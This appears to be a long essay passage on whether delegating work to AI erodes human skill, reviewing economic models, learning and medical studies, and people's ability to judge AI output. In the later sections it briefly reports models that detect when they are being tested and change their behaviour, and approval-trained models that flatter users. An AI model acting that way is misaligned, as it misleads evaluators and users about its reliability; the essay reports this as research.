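Caosun and Aral distinguish two ways AI can leave a worker worse off. In a steady-state loss, the worker ends up worse off in the long run than they would have been without AI. In an augmentation trap, the worker is worse off over their whole career, even counting the early years when AI raised their output. Using AI can still be sensible if it leads to a steady-state loss but not an augmentation trap, because the early gains may outweigh the later losses.

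One example compares a worker planning a ten-year career with a manager who expects to stay for three years. The worker would use AI for 14% of the work and keep 86% of their potential skill. The manager would choose 26%, which would leave the worker with 75%. The manager gets the extra output now and leaves before most of the loss comes.

Running the model forward shows what these choices are worth to the worker. (This takes γ to be 1, which reproduces the usage figures.) In the table, output without AI is 1 a year. Career value adds up all future output but counts each year about 10% less than the one before, which is how this worker weighs the future. The last row adds someone whom Caosun and Aral don't consider, a worker who delegates every task the AI does better today and ignores the loss of skill:

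| Who decides | Long-run use of AI | Long-run skill | Output at first | Long-run output | Career value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Far-sighted worker | 14% | 86% | 1.15 | 0.99 | 10.25 |
| Manager with a three-year horizon | 26% | 75% | 1.24 | 0.94 | 10.07 |
| Worker who ignores the loss of skill | 48% | 52% | 1.30 | 0.75 | 8.74 |

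In the steady state, the far-sighted worker produces 1% less than they would have without AI. But their gains in the early years outweigh this loss, so they would have been right to accept both if offered them together at the start.

The manager's choice is worse for the worker but still slightly better than no AI. Output takes almost five years to fall below its original level, and by then the manager is gone. But workers may also value their skill for reasons that don't matter to the firm, such as being able to move to another employer or work on their own projects. If each unit of skill is worth even 4% as much to the worker outside the job as it produces in it, the manager's choice becomes an augmentation trap, leaving the worker worse off than if they had never used AI.

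Caosun and Aral prove that a far-sighted worker who chooses freely never falls into an augmentation trap. The worker could have chosen not to use AI at all, so if they use it, they must expect to be better off with it.

This is a strong reply to anyone who points to a fading skill and concludes that the person has made a mistake. A person can reasonably use up a skill as they might spend their savings, and having less at the end doesn't show that they spent too much. Comparing the end state with the starting point can also be unfair to delegation, because it leaves out everything the person gained in between.

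But the reply works only for people who take the later costs into account. The worker in the last row of the table is just as free to refuse the AI. Their output jumps by 30%, falls below its original level after a little more than two years, and settles 25% below it. Over their career they lose about an eighth of what they would have had without AI. They compare only what each task will yield that day, so their choices don't show that they prefer this result to working without AI. They behave like a manager who doesn't care about next year, but they bear the consequences themselves.

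A manager and a meliorating person also need different remedies. Caosun and Aral doubt that raising awareness will help, because their decision-maker already knows that skill fades and uses AI anyway. They propose judging managers partly on how capable their workers are several years later. Someone who has never thought about the loss of skill may benefit from hearing about it, although the dispenser experiment suggests that many would continue as before.

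Foresight doesn't prevent every loss of output. In Aouad and colleagues' model, AI raises output at any given level of skill, but people respond by putting in less effort, so fewer become highly skilled and average output can fall. Most of their findings hold even when people look ahead. However, the findings describe long-run outcomes and, like a steady-state loss, leave out what people gain on the way there.

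### Where the user's skill matters most

Whether someone is heading for a trap therefore depends largely on how much their AI's help relies on a skill they are losing. In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) gathers evidence on how this varies between kinds of work. In jobs that people can largely do by following written knowledge, beginners gain the most from AI. AI raised the productivity of the least experienced customer-support agents by 34%, compared with 14% for agents on average. In a study of consultants, those who had been below the median gained 43% and those above it gained 17%. This suggests the AI was supplying much of the skill.

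In work that requires more judgment, though, experienced people are less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to go back and forth with the AI on work of their own. Caosun and Aral similarly suggest that a tool is probably replacing skill if juniors use it most, and that its value probably depends on skill if it takes an expert to catch its mistakes.

These comparisons are between different people at one time, so they don't show what happens to one person whose skill is fading. Large gains for beginners also don't rule out a trap, because a new support agent who is 34% more productive with AI may still be much less productive than they would have been after ten years of practice.

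The answer can also change after someone starts delegating. Better models raise α, which moves more work toward automation that leaves people better off. Catrinescu expects AI to take over more tasks that once needed an expert, partly because experts who correct its work are helping to train it. But Caosun and Aral note that people tend to check a tool less as they get used to it, so they may get less out of the skill they still have. Someone who correctly judged that delegating their budget was worthwhile could be wrong about that a year later, even if they still use the same assistant for the same tasks.

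## Evidence on whether AI use erodes skill

The models of delegation assume that people lose skill as they hand over work. Researchers have tested this assumption on schoolchildren, programmers, doctors and others, but reports of their results tend to treat three different claims as one.

Suppose the assistant in the email story breaks down for a week and the person writes clumsy replies. At a minimum, we could conclude that they do worse without AI than if they had never used it. We could also conclude that they have lost a skill or never developed one they would otherwise have learned, or that relying on the assistant has left them worse off.

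Someone who works poorly during a week without their AI assistant may have lost the skill, or may only be out of practice and recover within days. Even if they have lost the skill, they aren't necessarily worse off if the assistant is soon available again.

### What happens when people lose access to AI

Almost anyone does worse without a useful tool than with it, so a good experiment compares people who have just lost the tool with similar people who never had it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practiced on problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook, some could use a plain chatbot running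 on GPT-4, and others could use a tutor version that gave hints without giving away the answer.

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% lower on the exam. Pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and did about as well on the exam as those without AI. The 17% drop was about 5 points out of 100, from an average of 32 on a hard exam, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

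Bastani and colleagues think pupils did worse mainly because they habitually asked the plain chatbot for solutions instead of working them out. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems, but they think its mistakes mattered less. The pupils didn't think they had learned less, so they could easily overlook the loss.

The exam came straight after practice, so it measured how much pupils learned from a single session. It couldn't show whether the gap lasted, and it didn't show that anyone had lost an ability they had before.

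Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three even shorter experiments, with adults they recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had an assistant that already knew the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows how people did on the last three problems:

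| Task | People counted | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is the most striking but the least reliable. The experiment excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and anyone with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so many people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

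That smaller gap is still good evidence that people do worse just after losing an assistant. It's much weaker evidence of lost skill, since adults don't forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just practiced on 11 similar problems, while many of the others had copied the assistant's answers. Those who lost the assistant may also have tried less hard once the work felt slow by comparison, an explanation that Liu and colleagues favor. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so nobody lost money by giving up.

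How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for hints may already have been keener to learn.

### Skills that people never learn

Failing to learn a skill as a beginner is different from losing an existing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar set of Python tools. Nearly all had at least four years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could ask an AI assistant for help or for the complete code. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

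The programmers who had used AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27. They averaged 50%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 17%, the same figure as in the Turkish experiment, but the two numbers measure different things. On a 100-point scale, the programmers' gap is about 15 to 17 points, roughly three times the pupils' 5 points.

The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The four who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own method, so we can't tell how much the method mattered.

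This is better evidence about skill than the fractions experiments because the quiz covered things that nobody knew beforehand. The AI users learned less, especially about finding errors in code, which may matter later if they have to check what an AI writes. But the researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as possible, and someone in a hurry might sensibly skip learning a tool they don't expect to use again.

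*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when the price was lower. People with AI seemed to improve less than people without it. Their rate of reward rose by 1.32 between the start and the end, compared with 1.95 for people without AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

A gap that appears within an hour might close by the next day. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several studies that cover longer periods. In one, 120 students studied either with unrestricted chatbot access or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Another study examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning website. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI can solve.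 Their later scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, as we would expect if many were letting AI do the work.

However, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite in a similar trial. Some students had an AI assistant for one learning session, and then everyone took a test without it. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to put an average student ahead of about 61% of those who had studied without AI. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and excluding them lowers the 0.27 estimate to as little as 0.15, depending on how the researchers identify them.

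Fan notes that the students who gained in this trial were mostly those who asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had it write text for them did no better once they lost access to it. In another trial, 968 adults practiced responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and suggested improvements, and their skill rose by almost one standard deviation. The losses appear mostly when the AI does the exercise for learners, and the gains when learners do the exercise themselves with the AI's help.

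### Years of practice among competitive programmers

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice on puzzles and compete for ratings, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for possible signs of it in users' practice, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick retries after a failure.

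Most of these users had never reached the finals of two elite contests that ban AI. In this group, users with stronger traces of AI use improved less after ChatGPT came out. Traces one standard deviation stronger were associated with gaining 18 fewer rating points, while the average user gained 300. Among users who had reached those finals, the traces had no clear relation to progress.

At the finals of one of these contests, the result was reversed. Among people who had started competing since AI coding tools arrived, those whose practice had shifted most toward the AI-like pattern tended to be on slightly better teams. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI keep out people who let it replace their practice, so those who get through have mostly used it to practice better.

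This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is thin. The result at the finals rests on 67 people and is only borderline significant. The AI-like habits didn't spread when new AI tools came out, and they increased most on problems that AI was bad at, so some may have nothing to do with AI. The rating is also an imperfect measure of unaided skill, because Codeforces can't stop people from using AI in its contests.

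If Yao is right, the users who improved less still gained skill, but more slowly than they could have. Yao calls this "erosion". For someone hoping to reach the elite finals, slower improvement could matter as much as forgetting.

### Whether experts lose skills they already had

The best-known evidence that experts can get worse after they start using AI comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which they search the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000, according to The Hospitalist. Their hospitals then introduced an AI that helps to spot growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of those they did without the AI in the three months after. The comparison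 covers 1,443 colonoscopies.

This is a large drop in something that matters to patients, but the study has serious weaknesses, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor will find, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of growths found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. A drop remained after statistical adjustment for some differences, but there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

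A later study in Norway found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
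|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before, so using AI doesn't seem to have improved or eroded their skills much.

The Norwegian study doesn't refute the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last stage. For the experienced doctors, the range of plausible results still includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which would be nearly as bad as in Poland. The Polish doctors also did these procedures while their hospitals were routinely using AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Someone who expects a computer to point out growths might scan less carefully on the days it is off. Their performance would then fall without any loss of skill, and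 they could perhaps correct this quickly once they noticed.

Evidence from other tools suggests that relying on them can erode skill. Margondai and colleagues cite research on pilots, whose hand-flying skills mostly survive automation while their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next gets worse. They also cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which declined faster over three years. The navigation study shows only a correlation, but three years is much closer to the time it might take someone to lose the habit of running their own affairs.

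### People who learned from the tool

Some customer service workers seem to have kept what they learned while using AI. In the call-center study where AI helped beginners most, agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before it was introduced, according to Yao. They may have picked up good replies by seeing the AI suggest them hundreds of times.

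People also get faster at a new job through ordinary practice, so the agents' increased speed doesn't show that they learned more than they would have without AI. Their speed doesn't measure the quality of their service either. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who rely on AI soon become helpless without it. It also comes from real workers doing their usual job during an ordinary failure of the tool.

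Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers that had more mixed results. AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, perhaps because some learned from the AI and others relied on it instead of learning.

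In chess, training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to choose every move. Someone whose email assistant sends replies without review gets no practice at replying.

The largest body of evidence on this side concerns calculators. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 classroom studies, and Ellington (2003) combined 54. Margondai and colleagues report that both found calculator use improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills, although many people had expected it to ruin children's arithmetic. This is far more evidence than any of the AI studies provides, and it gives us reason to doubt that handing over part of a task always weakens skill at the rest.

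But a pupil with a calculator still practices working out which numbers to divide, while a chatbot can do the whole problem. Margondai and colleagues give this as a reason why AI might not follow the pattern, though they call it a hypothesis without much support so far. The Turkish experiment fits the hypothesis well, since the tutor that left pupils part of the work did no measurable harm, while the chatbot that would do all of it did. If the hypothesis is right, the calculator studies are a good guide to the effects of an assistant that fixes someone's spelling, but a poor guide to the effects of one that writes their letters.

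### Whether anyone ended up worse off

Several of these studies show that people can do worse after losing access to AI, and a few give good reason to think they failed to learn something. Almost none shows that they were worse off overall, which depends on whether they will still have the tool when they need it and whether the skill is useful for anything else.

The Turkish pupils' grades, for example, depended on both the practice problems and the exam. The plain chatbot raised their practice scores by about 14 points out of 100 and lowered their exam scores by about 5. Unless the exam was worth more than about 72% of the combined mark, pupils with the chatbot got better marks overall, even though they had learned less.

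The same arithmetic applies to a tool that is available only some of the time. Someone who gains 14 points with it and loses 5 without it will gain overall if it is available more than about 28% of the time. Most AI assistants are available far more often than that. A study that always removes the assistant before the final test therefore measures people in a situation they may rarely face.

Schools teach mathematics partly to prepare pupils for later learning. Liu and colleagues point out that people need fractions to learn algebra, so a pupil who never masters fractions may be unable to follow later lessons even with AI. None of the experiments lasted long enough to measure such losses or what people did with the time and effort they saved.

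The studies of experts have a different gap. The fall in the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate doesn't show how many growths they find with AI, which is what matters for a hospital that always has it running. If the doctors did get worse without AI, the harm would be an externality, falling mainly on patients whose growths they missed.

Yao's study of competitive programmers probably comes closest to showing that people ended up worse off, since people who compete for a rating presumably want a higher one. But the study can't show that AI caused the 18-point shortfall in AI users' ratings, and some users may have been happy to accept a lower rating in exchange for more free time.

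### A study that could settle it

Fan concludes that existing research is not enough to determine whether AI is eroding skill across the population. The experiments are too small and too short, while AI companies' records cover millions of conversations but don't show what users can do alone. Fan proposes linking students' AI conversations, with their consent, to later tests without AI that include unfamiliar problems. Some students would get answers from the AI, and others would get hints or feedback. The study would need to follow thousands of students over several terms, because realistic effects may be small.

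Such a study could show whether people fail to learn. To find out whether they end up worse off, researchers would also have to follow them into their working lives and let them keep using AI. Suppose several firms gave 4,000 new accountants an AI assistant, randomly assigning each person one of two versions. One would produce finished work on request. The other would usually ask for the person's own attempt first, but they could skip that step when they were in a hurry.

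Comparing two versions is more practical than banning AI for half the group. In a pilot of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions lowered this only to about 25%. A ban that many participants broke within an hour wouldn't hold for years. Comparing versions also tests heavy delegation against what may be the best point to stop delegating.

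Every year, the researchers would test the accountants without AI to see whether their skills had diverged. But the main results would be things the accountants care about, such as their pay, their hours, the quality of their work with AI, and whether they can find another job. The researchers would record what happened when the assistant failed or gave bad advice, and would also count the gains of the early years. At the end, they would show each accountant what they could and couldn't do alone and ask whether they would choose the same assistant again.

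If the accountants who were given finished work had less skill but did just as well in every other way, they would have specialized successfully. If they fell behind even while using the assistant, and the early gains didn't make up for it, they would have been in a trap.

The main difficulty is that AI changes faster than careers do. The chatbot in the Turkish experiment got about half of its high-school problems wrong in 2023. Two years later, an AI from Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Margondai and colleagues note. The study would have to let the accountants' AI assistants improve as they would outside it, so by the time the results came in, nobody would still be using the versions the accountants had started with.

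## Losing the ability to judge the AI

Someone who has forgotten how to draw up a budget can still do well by leaving it to an assistant, as long as they would notice if the assistant started getting it wrong. They are in more danger if noticing mistakes requires the skill they have forgotten. Economists have a useful way of telling which tasks are like this.

### What buyers can and can't check

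In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before buying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which buyers can't fully judge even after using them.

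Most purchases are a mixture of the three:

| | What a buyer can check beforehand | What using it reveals | What may never come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Mold, staleness | Taste | Pesticide residues |
| Car repair | The price | Whether the car runs | Whether it needed the new part |
| Medical advice | The doctor's qualifications | Whether the symptoms stop | Whether they would have stopped anyway |
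| AI-written code, for someone who can't program | Very little | Whether the program seems to work | A security hole |
| AI-written code, for a good programmer | Many of the mistakes | Most of the rest | A few subtle flaws |

A good result can hide unnecessary work. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car that needs only a small adjustment but gets a new engine. The car runs well either way, so the owner never learns that they paid for more than they needed. If the mechanic had done too little, the car would still be broken and the owner would know.

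Experts seem to treat people differently when those people can judge the advice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. We would expect this gap if surgeons sometimes recommend operations that an informed patient would refuse, though doctors' families may also be healthier.

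The last two rows of the table describe the same code. A programmer can read it before running it, so for them it is mostly a search good, while for everyone else much of it is a credence good. If the programmer forgets how to read code, they have to trust code they could once inspect, even though the AI's work hasn't changed.

People who lose the ability to do a task don't always lose the ability to judge the result. Someone who can't cook can still judge a meal, because the point of the meal is to please the person eating it. Some tasks are also hard to do but easy to check. Few people could work out by hand which two numbers multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Patients, however, can rarely judge a diagnosis, because checking it takes the same medical knowledge as making it.

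The person in the email story can therefore forget how to write a graceful reply and still recognize one, but if they forget what they knew about pensions, they can't tell whether the assistant is saving enough for them.

Economists who study credence goods worry mainly about fraud, and many of the usual remedies remove the motive for it. For example, some countries don't let doctors sell the drugs they prescribe. An intent-aligned assistant has no such motive, but it can still make honest mistakes, and a user who can't judge its work will miss those as easily as fraud.

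### Why it can be rational to trust without checking

Patients mostly do well by trusting doctors they can't judge, so it can be reasonable to rely on an expert you can't judge. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never seen the studies and couldn't assess the methods if they did. The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that their belief is still rational if they have good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for it. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because they would hold more beliefs they couldn't verify.

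Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that laypeople should usually defer to experts instead of doing amateur research. A patient can raise an objection, but the doctor has to decide whether it is a good one. Hardwig also holds that laypeople who believe something on an expert's word have evidence that the expert knows it, but no evidence for the belief itself. Almassi (2007) argues in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that we can reject this second claim and still accept how much people depend on experts.

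The most important part of Hardwig's account for delegation to AI is that a chain of people who trust one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient may trust a family doctor, who trusts a cardiologist, who has studied the scan. If the cardiologist only repeats what an AI reported about the scan, the chain ends with the AI. That may be fine if the AI reads scans well, but none of the people involved could tell if it didn't.

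One person losing the ability to judge an AI's work is much less serious than everyone losing it. Someone who can't read code can hire a programmer to check what an AI has written, but only while there are still programmers able to check it.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Suppose someone with $50,000 in savings asks two AI assistants whether to pay off the mortgage or invest the money, and gets opposite answers. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, such a person could assess either the question or the advisers. Assessing the question is unpromising for a novice because the experts know so much more. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, therefore discusses five kinds of evidence a novice could have about the advisers.

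One sign of expertise is how the experts argue. A novice who can't tell whether an argument is sound may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise but is warier of a quick, smooth delivery, which well-coached witnesses also have. With AI, a smooth delivery is almost no evidence of expertise, because assistants write fluently whether they are right or wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. Explanations may not help either. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites a finding that people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when it explained them, but got no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The person with the mortgage would probably learn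 more by having each assistant criticize the other's advice.

They could also ask more assistants and go with the majority. Goldman uses probability to show when agreement counts. Suppose a claim seems as likely to be true as false, and an expert who is right 80% of the time endorses it. The expert is four times as likely to do so if the claim is true, so the odds in its favor become 4 to 1, or 80%. When a second expert agrees, the odds grow by this factor:

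P(second agrees | first endorses the claim, and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees | first endorses the claim, and it is false)

If the second expert is as good as the first and works independently, the factor is 4 and the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second expert copies the first, both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Even when the second expert agrees with the first only 40% of the time, their agreement provides no evidence if it is equally likely whether the first is right or wrong.

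AI assistants are probably between these extremes, because companies train them on much of the same text. If a second assistant would agree with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by 1.5. That raises them to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

Credentials are another kind of evidence, and for AI the nearest equivalent is a test result. But tests mostly use questions with known answers, and those questions may have little in common with this person's finances. Tomašev and colleagues also cite studies in which leading models could tell when researchers were testing them and adjusted their behavior. Unlike a medical license, which covers the same doctor for decades, a test result can become outdated overnight if a company replaces the model behind its assistant.

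A novice can also ask what the experts stand to gain. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. The person with the mortgage could find out whether either assistant's maker earns commission on investments. A bias that every expert shares is harder to detect. Developers commonly train models on people's approval, which may encourage all the models to flatter users. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which flattering models took users' side more often than human judges did, and this made users trust them more.

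Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Ordinary people can't work out today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that date will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right deserves trust even from people who can't follow the calculations. AI is easier to test this way than any human expert, because it can answer thousands of old questions with known answers in an afternoon. But the person with the mortgage could have to wait twenty years to find out which assistant was right.

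### Organizations that can't assess what they buy

Governments can also lose the ability to judge. The political scientist Donald Kettl argued in *Sharing Power* (1993) that a government that hires contractors has to be a smart buyer, one that knows what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought. He described agencies that had contracted out so much work that they had too few knowledgeable staff left to answer those questions. Each contract may have made sense by itself, but officials who never do a kind of work struggle to learn how to judge it, and those who already know how may leave to work for the contractors.

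In a well-known industrial case, Boeing had suppliers around the world design and build most of the major sections of its 787 airliner, and planned mainly to join them together. Some sections arrived unfinished or didn't fit. The first 787 reached a customer in September 2011, more than three years late. Earlier that year Jim Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, admitted that the company had given work to firms without enough experience and then failed to supervise them properly.

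The 787 only partly supports Kettl's argument. A new material and a strike also caused delays. Boeing had supervised too little, but it hadn't lost the ability to supervise. It still employed many people who could build aircraft, which helped it take some of the work back. Boeing also discovered the faults, because pieces of fuselage that don't fit together are hard to overlook. If the faults had been as hard to see as a security hole in a program, the company might have delivered the aircraft on time and learned about them much later.

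### Supervising AI with skills that AI may weaken

Some of the people who build AI worry about losing the ability to judge its work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. These employees used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it, and they described checking much of the rest. Some feared that using Claude was weakening the coding skills they needed to check it, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried much more about becoming unable to use AI safely than about becoming unable to work alone.

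These engineers' trust in Claude also grew in a way that could mislead them. They tended to delegate work that was easy to check or didn't matter much, and many moved on to more complex tasks over time. One compared this to using Google Maps at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Starting this way is sensible, but success on tasks that are easy to check is weak evidence that Claude will do well on tasks that are hard to check. Engineers are also less likely to notice mistakes on those harder-to-check tasks, so their trust may not fall when it should.

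Other engineers weren't worried. One said their skills were fading but would return if they ever needed them. Another argued that the fear of getting rusty assumes people will someday go back to coding as they did before AI. That is a good answer to someone who misses writing code by hand, but somebody will still have to judge Claude's code even if nobody writes their own again. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognized as a problem.

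The survey is evidence of what these people feared, but it didn't test whether they were missing more mistakes. Their answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to reply.

Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn of a future in which people can delegate work but can't accurately judge the outcome. They draw on a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Automation takes over the routine cases and leaves people with the rare, difficult ones that the routine cases used to prepare them for. The researchers suggest giving people some tasks that an AI would otherwise do, purely to keep them in practice. Some of Anthropic's engineers already do this on their own initiative.

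Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the people who do it. People who have to approve one action after another stop reading what they approve. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. If companies train models on users' approval, the models may get better at producing work that tired people will accept.

The paper reviews other people's research, much of it on tiredness and inattention, which a break can cure. Someone who has lost the skill to judge the work won't find the mistake even when rested. The two problems look the same from outside, though, because in both cases a person approves bad work.

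### How a better AI can leave more mistakes

Improvements in the AI might make up for what its user no longer notices. Suppose an assistant does 1,000 tasks and gets 10% of them wrong, and its user catches 80% of the mistakes. The user misses 20. A new version then makes half as many mistakes, but by now the user catches only 20% of them:

| | Mistakes made | Share caught | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed |
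|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, skilled user | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Better AI, skilled user | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Better AI, less skilled user | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Much better AI, nobody checks | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 |

If *e* is the AI's error rate and *d* is the share of errors the user catches, the share of tasks with an undetected error is *e*(1 − *d*). Suppose the AI's error rate halves, but the share of errors the user catches falls from 80% to 20%. Twice as many errors then go undetected. To be no worse off than before, the user must still catch at least 60% of them.

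The user used to find 80 mistakes in every 1,000 tasks and now finds 10, so they will probably think the AI has become eight times as reliable, when it is only twice as reliable. This mistake gives them a reason to check even less.

But if the AI improves enough, the user's skill becomes unnecessary. An AI that gets only 2% of tasks wrong leaves no more mistakes when nobody checks its work than the old AI did when a skilled user checked it.

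Missing more mistakes can also be worthwhile if it saves enough time. Suppose the user cut their checking from one minute a task to 15 seconds. Over the 1,000 tasks, they save 750 minutes and miss 20 more mistakes than they did with the old AI, which is worthwhile if each of those mistakes loses them less than 37.5 minutes. But a user who misses more mistakes because they have lost the skill, and still spends a full minute on each task, has no saved time to make up for them.

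### Judging by results

People can often judge an AI without examining its work, by waiting to see what happens. Heydari describes a trial of breast cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, an AI helped to spot cancers and to decide whether each scan needed one radiologist or two. With the AI, radiologists did 44.3% less reading and found about as many cancers. A follow-up counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the radiologists may have missed. The group with AI did no worse on that measure, and it caught a larger share of all cancers without a higher rate of false alarms.

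The researchers could rely on results, without anyone having to judge how the AI had read any particular scan, because they had a comparison group and every missed cancer was likely to show up eventually.

A person with an AI assistant usually has neither advantage. They see how their life turned out, but not how it would have gone with different advice. Some results take decades to appear, like those of a pension plan. Others never become visible, as when an assistant declines an invitation that would have led to a friendship.

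People also tend to judge the results they get with AI against what they could do alone, which is a poor standard if their own ability is changing. Heydari gives an example in which a person's score without AI falls from 80 to 70 while their score with AI falls from 90 to 85. The AI's contribution seems to have grown from 10 points to 15, although the person's work with it has got worse.

### Checking one AI with another

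Another AI might catch mistakes that people can't. Suppose a second AI reviews the work of the better assistant in the table and catches 90% of its 50 mistakes, leaving five. The less skilled user catches one of those, so four get through, far fewer than the 20 that a skilled user missed with the old AI.

This assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any mistake. If half of the mistakes instead come from a blind spot that both AIs share, the checker misses all 25 of those and catches 90% of the rest, leaving 27 or 28. The user catches a fifth of those left, so about 22 get through. Tomašev and colleagues similarly list dependence on a few underlying models as a threat to the whole system, because one flaw can cause failures everywhere at once.

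Using AIs from different companies helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Somebody has to know what the mistakes are to find out how much they differ. A person could compare two AIs on old problems with known answers, but would learn less about how their mistakes differ on new kinds of problems.

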